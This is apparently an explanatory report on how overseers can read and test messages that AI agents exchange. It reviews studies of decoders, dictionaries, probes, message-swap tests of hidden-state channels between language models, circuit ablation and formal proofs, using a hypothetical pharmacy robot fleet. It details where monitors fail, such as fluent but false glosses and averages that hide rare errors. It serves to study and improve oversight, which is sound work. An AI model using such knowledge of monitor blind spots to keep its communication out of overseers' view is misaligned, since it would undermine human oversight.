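A translation can pass a behaviour test and fail a belief test. In the thought experiment about shapes, this happens when a listener hears "few" instead of "hexagon" but still pulls the right lever. It could also happen in the pharmacy if the decoder turned a report of a chemical spill in corridor 4 into "corridor 4 busy". The supervisor would correctly send the other robots by another route, but might then send a porter to check on the queue, unaware of the spill.

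The belief test on the driving game gave these results, where a random guess is right half the time:

| Speaker | Listener | Translation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | None needed | 85% |
| Person | Model listener | None needed | 77% |
| Car | Model listener | Matching beliefs | 57% |
| Car | Model listener | Random phrase | 50% |
| Car | Model listener | Phrase people most often use in similar situations | 45% |

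Matching beliefs was the best of the three translation methods, but it beat guessing by only 7 points, compared with 35 points when the cars read each other's messages directly. The method did much better on two simpler games, in which players described colours or photographs of birds. On colours, the model listener did slightly better with translated agent messages than with descriptions written by people. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better way to describe colours and that translation preserved it.

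The behaviour test was much less sensitive. Cars that shared a code completed 71% of their games. Cars that received human messages through the belief-matching translator completed 67%, as did cars that used the conventional translator. Cars that received randomly chosen translations completed 64%. Random translation scored only 7 points below a shared code, so a good completion rate is hardly evidence that the translations are right. The average reward separated the methods somewhat better, at 1.35 for random translation, 1.54 for belief matching and 1.93 for a shared code.

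The behaviour test also measured only how well a car could use translated human messages, because the researchers replayed a recorded person's moves and messages and ignored anything the car sent back. An overseer instead needs to understand what the cars send.

### A judge that disagrees with people

The model listener in the belief test was a simple statistical model that scored each pair of sentence and situation by the words in the sentence, ignoring their order, so it would treat "robot 3 is waiting for robot 5" and "robot 5 is waiting for robot 3" as the same message. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched people's judgments 83% of the time on colours, 77% on birds and 77% on driving, and they took this as a reason to trust it as a proxy for people.

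Those figures allow only limited conclusions about human readers. When the model listener and a person disagree in a choice between two situations, exactly one of them is right, so their scores can differ by at most the share of judgments on which they disagree. For translated driving messages, the model listener scored 57% and disagreed with people on 23% of judgments, so people could have scored anywhere from 34% to 80%. That range includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% that the model listener scored on human messages.

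The gap also weakens comparisons between decoders. Belief matching beat the conventional method by 12 points, less than the 23-point disagreement. The ranking holds for human readers only if the model listener's mistakes affect both methods about equally. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The model listener's agreement rate on driving, 77%, is the same as its score on messages that people wrote. The two may be one measurement. If so, 77% is how often the model recovered what a human speaker had seen. Nobody measured how often it agreed with a human listener, so the other 23% doesn't measure disagreement with one.

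Testing glosses of hazard reports on a model listener could save the pharmacy few human judgments. Even if the model listener read every gloss correctly, the staff would have to show that supervisors disagree with it on at most 0.1% of hazard glosses to conclude that supervisors would misread at most 0.1%. At 95% confidence, that takes 2,995 human judgments with no disagreements, as many as testing the supervisors directly.

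### Translation without paired examples

The driving-game decoder needed records of people playing the same game, which rarely exist for working robots. Levy and colleagues trained a decoder without such records. They first trained it on a large body of English text, then adapted it to the agents' messages. They then trained it to repair deliberately damaged sentences and to translate sentences into the other language and back.

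The agents communicated well, finding the right picture 94% to 97% of the time with one distractor, depending on the game, and 71% to 80% of the time with nine. The translations of their messages scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07, so the program was clearly finding real information in the trained agents' messages. The same method scored 5.65 when translating Chinese picture captions into English, though it had far fewer captions than agent messages to learn from.

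Another measure, CLIP, scores how well a sentence fits a picture and doesn't depend on the wording of a caption. Human captions scored 0.29, translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.15, and translations of trained agents' messages scored 0.18 to 0.19. The trained agents' scores were between a fifth and a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human score.

Levy and colleagues found that the translations usually captured the main objects or theme of a picture but not the fine details. That may be enough for choosing between protocols, but a hazard report often depends on details like these. "A robot carrying a box" is a fair summary of a message about a robot carrying a leaking box and would score well against most captions, but it omits the leak.

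The errors are also fluent. The researchers attribute the mouse that appeared at the end of one gloss to the narrow range of caption lengths in the training data. When a message contains less information than a caption, the program apparently adds something plausible to fill the space. Such a false, specific claim is called a confabulation, and nothing in the gloss marks it as less reliable than the rest.

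Translation was worst in the game where the agents' messages varied most. When the distractors came from the same broad category as the target, agents used 73% of the available vocabulary and produced the most new messages, and the BLEU score was 6.1. The highest score, 9.2, came when each distractor was from a different category. This fits the idea that unusual messages are harder to translate, but four games are too few to establish it, and the researchers didn't report scores by message frequency.

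The lack of correlation between training runs makes these scores a poor guide to a new protocol, and so does the choice of channel settings. The researchers tried many settings before translating and kept those with the best results, so an arbitrary protocol might do worse.

They also proposed a better test for future work: translating each gloss back into the agents' code and checking whether the receiver still understands the details of the original message. A gloss that omits the leak would fail if the receiver needed to know about it. Unlike captions, this test would measure how faithful the gloss is to the agents' use of the code.

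### A dictionary that worked best on rare messages

The receiving agent did act as the judge in *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024). The study used a game that forces agents to refer to numbers by position. The receiver sees a sequence of different numbers. The sender sees only a window of five from that sequence, with the target blanked out, and must send three symbols, each from a set of 26. It might see 4, 3, blank, 16, 13 and have to convey something like "the number after 3". In all 16 trained pairs, the receiver chose the right number more than 98% of the time.

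To build a dictionary, the researchers measured how strongly each message, or part of a message, was associated with each feature of the sender's window. For a message x and a feature y, the measure is

NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / (−log p(x, y))

where p is a frequency in the recorded data. It equals 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. The division by −log p(x, y) means that a rare pairing can score as high as a common one. This helps with rare messages, but it has a cost. A message that occurs once in 10,000 records, in a situation that also occurs once, scores a perfect 1, and so would a coincidence.

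They then used the dictionary in reverse. They picked messages from it, built a situation that each one should describe, and checked whether the receiver chose the right number. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Kind of message | Example | Average | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for a position in the sequence | 22-22-22: the target is last | 90% | 94% |
| Fixed code for a number and its place | 12-16-14: 15 is just left of the target | 36% | 37% |
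| Built from parts, number only | 0-2 in the last two places: 18 | 22% | 28% |
| Built from parts, number and place | 7-0-2: the target is two to the right of 18 | 30% | 78% |

The paper's claim of over 94% accuracy "for certain dictionaries" refers to the first row. Those messages occur when the target is at or next to one end of the sequence, which happens in only 1% to 2% of the data. These rare messages were by far the easiest to decode. If the fixed position codes are 1.5% of traffic and the rest decode at between 22% and 36%, the mean is between 23% and 37%. That mean doesn't show that one rare kind is 90% readable, and a mean can hide rare failures just as easily.

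These scores apply to a narrower task than an overseer's. The researchers tested only situations that the dictionary could describe, so messages missing from the dictionary didn't lower the score. They also tested whether the agents understood messages produced with the dictionary. A dictionary can pass that test and still leave an overseer unable to follow the agents' own messages, because the agents may have other ways of expressing the same thing.

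### Do rare meanings get the hardest codes?

Lipinski and colleagues suggest that the agents use fixed codes for the ends of the sequence because those situations are rare. Building a rare message from reusable parts brings no benefit, and a fixed string could be compressed to a single symbol. If this holds generally, rare meanings would get fixed codes, which are the hardest to infer.

A message that is hard to infer from the rest of a code can still be easy to decode from examples. Anyone with a log that shows 22-22-22 next to a hundred sequences whose last number was the target can look up what it means. Without such examples, they couldn't read the message however well they understood the rest of the code. The pharmacy's few hazard reports are spread over many drugs and wards, so its log may have one example of some hazards and none of others.

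The agents might also use a fixed code for a target at the end of the sequence because it is simple to describe, rather than because it is rare. The word "last" identifies it without naming any other number, so they might use a fixed code for it even if it came up half the time. A leak of a particular drug on a particular ward is rare but not simple to describe.

De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, varied frequency directly. In their simulation, a situation is a list of 16 yes-or-no properties, and a message is a string of 16 bits. A tutor shows a pupil 320 messages with their meanings. The pupil learns from them and becomes the next tutor, and this repeats for 50 generations. Pupils see only a fraction of the 65,536 possible situations and have to guess the rest, which over the generations pushes the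 language towards regular, reusable parts.

The researchers first made some whole situations much more common than others, following Zipf's law, where the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common situation then makes up about 8.6% of draws, while the 10,000th comes up about once in 117,000. The language still became regular, but the most common situations took the longest to get regular codes. The researchers compare them to the English verb "to be", which stays irregular because everybody hears it constantly. A rare verb such as "to research" has to be regular, or learners would get it wrong. On this evidence, rare meanings get the codes that are easiest to infer, the opposite of what Lipinski and colleagues suggest.

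The result changed when the researchers applied the skew to the properties instead. The most common property was true half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the sixteenth about 3% of the time. Pupils reliably learned signals for the properties that were often true, but not for the rare ones, and the language never stabilised from one generation to the next. De Ponte and colleagues think that learners have little reason to encode a property systematically when it is almost always false. Rarer situations got less regular messages when the skew was on blocks of one, two or four properties, but more regular messages when it was across single properties. The effect of rarity evidently depends on how the rare situation is made up.

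A pharmacy hazard looks more like a rare property than a rare whole situation, since "leaking" is nearly always false and can apply to any drug on any ward. This is only a weak reason for concern, because the simulated pupils copy a tutor and are not penalized for missing a rare property, whereas robots trained with a heavy penalty for ignoring leaks would have an incentive to mark them clearly.

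Agents can also get better at a task without their code becoming more regular. When *CtD* (2026) let agents based on recurrent neural networks use longer messages, their success at the task rose in almost every case, while the regularity of their messages fell or stayed the same. Agents whose channel instead used a learned codebook improved on both measures until the messages were as long as the phrases they had to convey.

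Laboratory codes may also contain too few rare symbols to answer the question. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) plots how often each symbol occurs in invented and human languages. Human languages have a long tail of rare words. In the invented languages, the more common symbols have similar frequencies, and then frequency drops abruptly to almost zero. A test set drawn from such a code therefore has few symbols comparable to a human language's rare words.

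A direct test would be to train the same robots many times in a simulator and vary how often leaks occur, for example one message in ten in some runs and one in a thousand in others. The rare hazard would change between runs to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a hazard being simple. Researchers would then train the decoder on a log with some combinations removed, such as leaks on ward 6, and test it on those combinations. If rarity leads to fixed codes, the decoder should read messages about leaks on ward 6 in the runs where leaks were common and fail where they were rare. Repeating the experiment with a large penalty for missed leaks would show whether high stakes counteract the effect.

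### Probes and automatic rules

Some researchers use a probe to test what a code contains without translating it. In the experiment in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, two agents had to reach a treasure on a five-by-five grid and stand on it together, and they could send each other one of four symbols at each step. The probe, a classifier, scored 58%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The probe's mean score of 58% partly reflects what the agents left out of their messages. Two of the four symbols made up 77% of the traffic. If the four situations are equally common, each of those two symbols can give the right answer in at most 25% of cases, and the other two symbols add at most 23%, so even a perfect reader of single symbols could score no more than 73%. A mean of 58% is also compatible with very uneven results, such as the probe always recognising two situations and recognising the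 other two only 16% of the time.

The paper's numbers need checking. It reports 2.6 bits of entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols are, but four symbols can carry at most 2 bits, and at the reported frequencies they could carry no more than about 1.8. Di Zhang, the paper's author, lists tests on new tasks as future work, so the 58% applies only to the small grid where the agents learned.

A probe also can't show that the receiver uses the information the probe finds. Lowe and colleagues trained agents but replaced their messages with random ones before delivery, so the original messages could not influence anyone. In the smallest game, the statistical link between a sender's messages and its next action was 0.198, almost the same as the 0.202 in ordinary training. A probe trained on those messages could therefore predict that action better than chance. The link was a by-product of using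 one network to choose both messages and actions, and it almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues looked for rules instead. Their algorithm groups messages by an attribute of the picture, such as the shape of the first object, and finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups. Each picture in their simpler dataset shows two shapes in some arrangement, for instance a filled circle to the top left of a cross. In one set of agents, seven of the ten positions in every message never changed. The algorithm linked the other three to the shapes and to whether they were filled, and it found that no position conveyed how the shapes were arranged.

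That last finding is useful for oversight because it shows what the agents cannot be telling each other by any rule of this kind. If the robots' code had no position for a drug's temperature, nobody should expect a warning about a warm one. But the method works best on regular codes. On photographs, some agents used whole strings for single ideas, such as one combination of 4s and 18s for skateboarding, and the researchers say the algorithm may struggle with such codes. If rare hazards do get fixed strings, the method would be weakest at decoding warnings about them. The researchers report finding between 6 and 25 rules per sender, but not how often a person using those rules would read a message correctly.

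### Success on unfamiliar inputs

Agents can keep succeeding on inputs unrelated to their training, which makes their codes harder to interpret. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents to pick out one of two photographs and then tested them on random noise, which contains no dogs, weapons or anything else that a symbol could name. The agents still succeeded more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

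| Training | Same photographs for both agents | Different photographs of the same objects | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Agents see different photographs of the same objects | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents from the first version of the game did better on noise images than when the sender and receiver looked at two different photographs of a beaver. They had evidently learned to compare low-level features of the two images. When the researchers switched which of two noise images was the target, the most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that a symbol indicates how the target differs from the other image and has no fixed meaning.

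A dictionary compiled for this code from photographs would still translate every symbol when the agents were shown noise, for example as "beaver", and the receiver would still pick the right image. A monitor of the agents' success rate would show a small dip at most. In the pharmacy, the robots might likewise coordinate smoothly through a fire alarm while every translation on the supervisor's screen was wrong. The result comes from a simple game with two candidates and one symbol per message, and richer tasks may force agents to develop more stable meanings. Even so, it shows that agents' good performance in a new situation is not evidence that the old dictionary applies.

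Even a perfect decoder has limits when agents fail on new material. Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained agents on 80 combinations of shapes and arrangement and reserved the other 20 for testing. On this dataset, the receivers picked the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% on photographs, which the researchers think are easier to tell apart because they are more varied. Some of the messages about new combinations probably carried too little information for any reader. A faithful gloss of such a message can still lack the fact a supervisor needs, and a decoder score based only on the message would not count this as an error.

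### What the designs leave out

None of these experiments planted a hazard, though this would be easy. Researchers could make one picture in a thousand show a fire, penalise the agents heavily for missing it, and check how the decoder translates the resulting messages. They would know which picture prompted each message, and they could use the receiver's reaction to confirm that the message had conveyed the fire before attributing a miss to the decoder.

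Error rates by kind of message are almost as scarce. Lipinski and colleagues come closest, with separate scores for each kind of code, which ranged from 22% to 90%. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) sorts words by how often they appear in a language model's training text, from once to more than 512 times, and scores eight model designs separately in each group. A similar test of an invented protocol would group messages by how often their meaning occurs, with separate groups for planted hazards and for situations missing from the training data. About 225 messages per group are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% with a standard error of 2 points. That is too coarse to support an error limit of 0.1%, but it would reveal a decoder that gets 98% of routine messages right and only 60% of messages about leaks.

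The judges in these experiments also faced no time pressure. The automated ones (a model listener, a set of captions, a receiving agent and a classifier) had no attention that could lapse between messages, and none of them had to decide whether to stop a robot. The 15 people who matched descriptions to flags for Carmeli and colleagues were choosing among ten flags and had no other job to do at the same time. A realistic trial would show glosses to pharmacy supervisors at the normal rate of traffic, about 15 an hour, with a planted hazard every few days, and record whether the supervisor noticed the hazard, understood it and stopped the right robot in time.

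## Tests that alter a message or look for the worst case

A trial with supervisors would show whether glosses help people act in time, but not whether the glosses are true, because a supervisor can believe a gloss and stop the right robot even if the message meant something else to the robots. To check whether a gloss is true, testers have to experiment on the agents. They can change a message and watch what the receiver does, or search for the inputs on which an explanation fails worst.

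### Why a convincing gloss may be false

Researchers trying to explain how neural networks reach their answers met this problem before anyone scored glosses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused plausible explanations with faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. A program trained to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

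They conclude that people's ratings can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A rating instead measures how well the explanation fits what the rater expects. They also reject reference answers written by people, because those answers reflect what a model should do, and an explanation has to be accurate even when the model is wrong. By this standard, the captions that Levy and colleagues used to score translations measured plausibility.

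Better performance at a task doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that led to its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights show what led to the answer. A decoder could help the pharmacy's supervisor in the same way. If it gave fluent glosses for routine messages and garbled ones for anything unusual, a supervisor who checked every robot with a garbled gloss would catch many hazards without reading a hazard report.

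The ban on human judgment may be too strict for messages. Nobody can look up a network's reasoning, but a message has a cause and an effect outside the network. Staff who stage a leak know what probably caused the message and can record what the receiving robot does.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be faithful everywhere. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must go wrong on some inputs. They therefore ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or region of inputs. For the pharmacy, that means a separate faithfulness grade for hazard reports.

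Automatic measures also have problems. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six of them. On one sentence from a film review, one measure ranked an explanation the best of four and another ranked the same explanation the worst. Many of these measures delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) object that a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything the model has seen, so the answer may change because the sentence is damaged rather than because the deleted words were important.

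They instead look for small edits that flip the model's decision, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a different name, and check that the explanation changes too. An explanation that stays the same has failed, because the model must have reached its two answers differently. They call the test necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change and still be wrong. They score each method by its average over all the pairs they find, which could hide a kind of edit for which its explanations never change.

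This test suits invented codes because the messages are short and the symbols are discrete. In Levy and colleagues' game, a message has six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, so 378 other strings differ from it by one symbol. A tester could give the receiver all 378 and pick out those that change its choice. If the decoder gives the same gloss to the original message and to one of these, it has missed a difference that changes the receiver's choice. The tester should keep only strings that the sender uses, since an unfamiliar string can confuse the receiver for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

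### Swapping one message for another

Testers can also replace a message with a real one taken from another context. Researchers have developed this substitution test furthest for hidden-state messages, which are sets of internal numbers that one language model passes to another without turning them into words. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes several kinds, of which the most informative is the key-value cache, a model's working record of the text it has processed so far. In LatentMAS, the system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents pass this record from one to the next. Its developers report that these agents are more accurate than agents that exchange text and generate far fewer words.

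A gain in accuracy doesn't reveal what the message contributed, because a receiver might do better with almost any extra input. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) separate the possibilities as follows:

1. They let the sender work on a problem, pass its message to the receiver and record whether the receiver's answer is right.
2. They run the receiver on the same problem with no message.
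3. They run it with a message that the sender produced for a different problem from the same test, of roughly the same length.
4. They run it with a message that the receiver produced for itself by the same method, using the same amount of computing.

Everything else about the receiver stays fixed. Comparing runs 3 and 2 gives the effect of receiving any well-formed message, and comparing runs 1 and 3 gives the value of content about this particular problem. The two add up exactly:

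accuracy with the message − accuracy with none = (accuracy with another problem's message − accuracy with none) + (accuracy with the message − accuracy with another problem's message)

Comparing runs 1 and 4 shows what a separate agent adds to what the receiver could have worked out alone.

Zhang and Emu applied the test to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model. Their benchmarks were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The effects below are in percentage points of accuracy.

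| Benchmark | Model | Total effect | Kept by another problem's message | Due to this problem's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

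More than half of the 15-point gain on MATH-500 remained when the receiver got a message about a different problem. On GSM8K, the smaller model's total effect was close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. A reader who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that the messages made no difference.

The samples were small. The smaller model's MATH-500 result comes from 60 problems, each run once, so 15 points is nine problems, which split into five and four. The 95% confidence interval for the content effect is 0.42 to 12.50 points, or a quarter of a problem to seven and a half problems. The results for self-generated messages are also uncertain. On GSM8K, the smaller model's messages beat those from other problems but scored 2 points below messages the receiver had made for itself, and the interval for that difference included zero.

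Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger audit of the same system, with five runs of 500 problems for each comparison. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, they found a content effect of 1.52 points, compared with Zhang and Emu's 5.17. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap, and Zhang and Emu's smaller sample probably contributed. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues showed that the content effect was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had claimed. They couldn't establish this for a model from another family. Some of their problems came from public training sets, which the models may have memorised. Memorisation would make a receiver less dependent on messages.

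Their results also show why a blank message is a poor control. On medical exam questions, replacing the message with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the message from another question lowered it by only 0.4. A tester who tried only the blank message would have credited the message's content with a benefit that almost any well-formed message provides.

### When the receiver needs the message

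Cheng and colleagues then made the receiver depend on the sender's message. The sender saw four pairs, each linking a made-up name to a made-up signal word. The receiver saw one signal word and had to pick the matching name from four options. With the sender's message, Qwen3-8B was right all 1,500 times. When the sender had seen a list that didn't contain the answer, the receiver was right 24% of the time, about what guessing would give.

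When given a message from another example, the receiver was right only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Nearly two-thirds of its answers matched the other example's list, so it was following the wrong message. In the same test on two other systems, one receiver picked up private facts only some of the time, and the researchers detected no transfer in the other. An exchange of hidden states between two agents is therefore weak evidence that they share information.

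A hazard report in the pharmacy resembles the invented pairs, because one robot has seen the leak and the others have not. Many routine messages resemble the benchmarks, because a robot at the lift can see that the lift is free. If staff swapped messages at random, the average effect on the robots' success might be close to zero, and even a proven limit of 2.8 points would allow the message to decide the outcome in one case out of 36. The staff would have to test hazard reports separately, as with decoding accuracy.

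### What a message contains and what a receiver uses

A substitution test measures whether a hidden-state message is used, but researchers can also test what information the message contains, whether or not it is used. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines a system of four agents that worked on mathematics, science questions and programming. A simple linear classifier could identify both the type of task and each agent's role from the hidden states almost perfectly. The states left most of the available numerical space unused, and the information in them largely overlapped from one agent to another.

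The hidden states also indicated whether an answer was correct, most strongly in the network's middle layers. But the signal was just as strong in a single model working alone, so it comes from the underlying model rather than from collaboration. A monitor trained to predict from the messages whether an agent is right might be accurate and still reveal nothing about what one agent had told another. Lowe and colleagues found a similar result in simpler agents, whose messages predicted their actions even when no other agent received them.

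Another 2026 ICML paper, *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, reports that the system did as well or better on mathematics and science when no hidden states passed between agents. The agents benefited from working together only on programming, where agents that exchanged text did substantially better still. This fits the finding of Cheng and colleagues that a message's content matters little when the receiver can solve the problem alone.

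An overseer who sees a high score for reading hidden-state messages should therefore ask what information the classifier extracts from them. The pharmacy's staff could probably train one to tell lift messages from drawer messages with near-perfect accuracy, but it might not distinguish a leak in drawer 12 from a routine delivery there.

### Testing a fact without translating it

A swap can show that a message carries one specific fact, even if nobody can read the message. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connected agents built on diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Each message was four lists of 128 numbers. In one task, the first agent knew which of ten slots it needed, and the second had a table of the slots' codes but didn't know which slot the first needed. The first agent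 therefore had to ask, and the second had to reply.

The first agent gave the correct code every time with the right messages and 9.8% of the time with none. When the researchers then changed the entry in the second agent's table but not the first agent's information, the first agent gave the new code in 100% of cases. They argue, correctly, that such a result shows what a message conveys without anyone having to translate it into a sentence.

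They also split the evidence for school science questions between two agents. The receiving agent was right 72.6% of the time with no messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. Getting the wrong messages reduced accuracy much more than getting none, which matters to anyone thinking of editing or replacing suspicious messages instead of blocking them.

The researchers had trained the channel to carry particular facts, and they knew which fact to change. An overseer of an invented protocol has only the decoder's gloss as a guess at the fact, but can test that guess by swapping messages. Suppose the pharmacy's decoder translates one message as "leak, drawer 12" and another as "leak, drawer 30". In a simulator, the tester delivers the second message in place of the first. If the glosses are faithful, the receiving robot should now avoid drawer 30.

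Two messages with the same gloss should also be interchangeable, and the tester should check this with the receiver in many different positions. For example, a robot already heading away from the ward may react the same way to messages about a leak and a blocked corridor, but a robot on its way to the drawer will react differently to each.

One of this test's three weaknesses on a real protocol would be that it measures what the receiver does with a message. If the receiver ignores a clear report of a leak, swapping the report will have no effect. But the supervisor would want to know about the leak even more because the other robots are ignoring it.

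The meaning may also be spread over a dialogue. When Gazzaev and colleagues allowed only one exchange, just before the final answer, the score on the slot task fell to 10.8%, because the second agent never learned which code to look up. On the science questions, one late exchange scored 87.8%, against 80.8% for four spread over the process. What a message contributes depends on when it arrives and on what came before. Replacing a robot's "yes" with a "yes" from another conversation would have no effect in a swap test, even though the two may answer different questions. The tester can swap whole conversations instead, but then can't tell which message carried the fact.

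Swapping a hazard report on a working ward could send a robot into a spill, so staff can run this test only in a simulator. The results are then open to the same doubts as those from any staged leak.

### Searching for the worst input

A swap can also test an explanation of a network's insides. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined three circuits that other researchers had found in small language models. The claim behind a circuit is that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the task. They tested it with a method called resample ablation:

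1. They run the full network on an input such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the park. John gave a necklace to" and record the probability it gives to each possible next word.
2. They run it on a second, corrupted input of the same form with different words, and record what each component passes to the others.
3. They run the first input again, but on every connection outside the circuit they substitute the value from the corrupted input.
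4. They measure the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

If the circuit contains everything that matters, the substitution should change little. The sentence above comes from the indirect-object task, where the right answer is "Mary". The docstring task is to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function. The greater-than task is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to 17" with a later year. The scores below cover the million pairs of ordinary and corrupted inputs the researchers tested for each task.

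| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

If these figures are in nats and the full network is certain that the next word is "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million. Even the average is poor, partly because the test was harsh. The circuit's discoverers had used corrupted inputs that differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ.

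The indirect-object circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active in romantic ones. The dataset had only eight objects, each equally likely, so those two made up a quarter of the inputs. The pattern still went unnoticed because researchers had been averaging the scores instead of reading the worst cases. With only eight objects, they also could not tell how the circuit behaves on the thousands of other things a person might give.

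In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file". For these pairs, the circuit predicted "file" even though the word didn't appear in the ordinary input, so something outside the circuit must contribute strongly to the task.

The greater-than circuit's worst score was about the same as the indirect-object circuit's average, and its most likely answer matched the full network's in all ten of its worst cases. The cause of these worst cases was also predictable. They combined a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted input ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

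The three circuits rank in the same order by mean as by maximum, so the average was a fair guide to which circuit was best. It was a poor guide to how bad the failures would be or whether they had a harmless explanation. The maximum was 2.5 to 3.1 times the mean for every circuit, including the one that held up, so a tester has to read the worst cases one by one. These 2024 results come from narrow tasks in small models. They show that a circuit can fail badly on ordinary inputs from its own task, but not how often circuits in larger models do.

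### Worst-case search on an invented code

The pharmacy's staff could apply resample ablation to a dictionary. Suppose the robots' messages have six symbols, and the dictionary defines three of them as the hazard, the drug and the ward. The tester keeps those three, fills the other three positions with symbols from randomly chosen messages, and measures how much the receiver's choice of action changes. If the dictionary captures everything that matters, the change should be small in every case.

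The tester then looks at the ten largest shifts. If they all involve refrigerated drugs, one of the unexplained symbols probably carries information about temperature. An average would not have revealed the link to refrigeration, and the test uses no captions or human ratings.

The method needs messages with separable parts, so it doesn't work on an atomic code such as "P4", where replacing any symbol destroys the message. Some combinations of parts may still be strings that no robot would send, and a large shift on such a string could reflect confusion instead of a missing meaning, so the tester would have to check the worst cases against the log.

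The search also needs inputs. Sentences about giving objects follow a template with a few slots, so a program can generate thousands of valid ones, and the right answer is always known. An invented protocol has no such template for its messages. A simulator can generate situations from a template, such as "robot finds [hazard] in [drawer] on [ward]", but only with hazards from the designer's list. A search that covers every combination may still miss the hazard that matters, just as the list of eight objects omitted most gifts.

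The largest failure a search finds is only a lower limit on the worst failure. The percentile bound uses a sample to set an upper limit for most inputs, but not all.

### Proofs about every input in a region

A proof can cover all the inputs that a search would miss, within limits that someone has to set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural-network verification, a technique in which software proves that a statement holds for every input in a continuous region. They start from a set of known inputs x and prove that

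‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f_G(z) is the full network's output on an input z, and f_C(z) is the circuit's output when the rest of the network is held at fixed values. The region is every input within a distance ε of x, and δ is the largest difference the tester will accept. If x is a picture, the region contains every picture whose pixels differ slightly from those of x.

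To get the proof, they join the full network and a copy of the circuit to a shared input, so the verification software can treat the pair as one network and bound the difference between its two outputs. They build the circuit by removing components from the full network one by one, keeping each removal only if the proof still holds. A second kind of proof allows the values outside the circuit to be any that an input from the region would produce. This addresses the weakness behind the "file" failure, where the result depended on which corrupted input the tester used.

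They compared their circuits with ones the same procedure found by checking only sampled inputs. The robustness figures show how often a circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Pictures | Time by sampling | Time with proof | Robust by sampling | Robust with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 100% |
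| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 100% |
| Taxiway images (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 100% |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with 16 neurons instead of 13 for the digits. Most circuits that passed on sampled inputs failed on some nearby input, so a faithfulness score on samples can be misleading even without any rare or unusual input.

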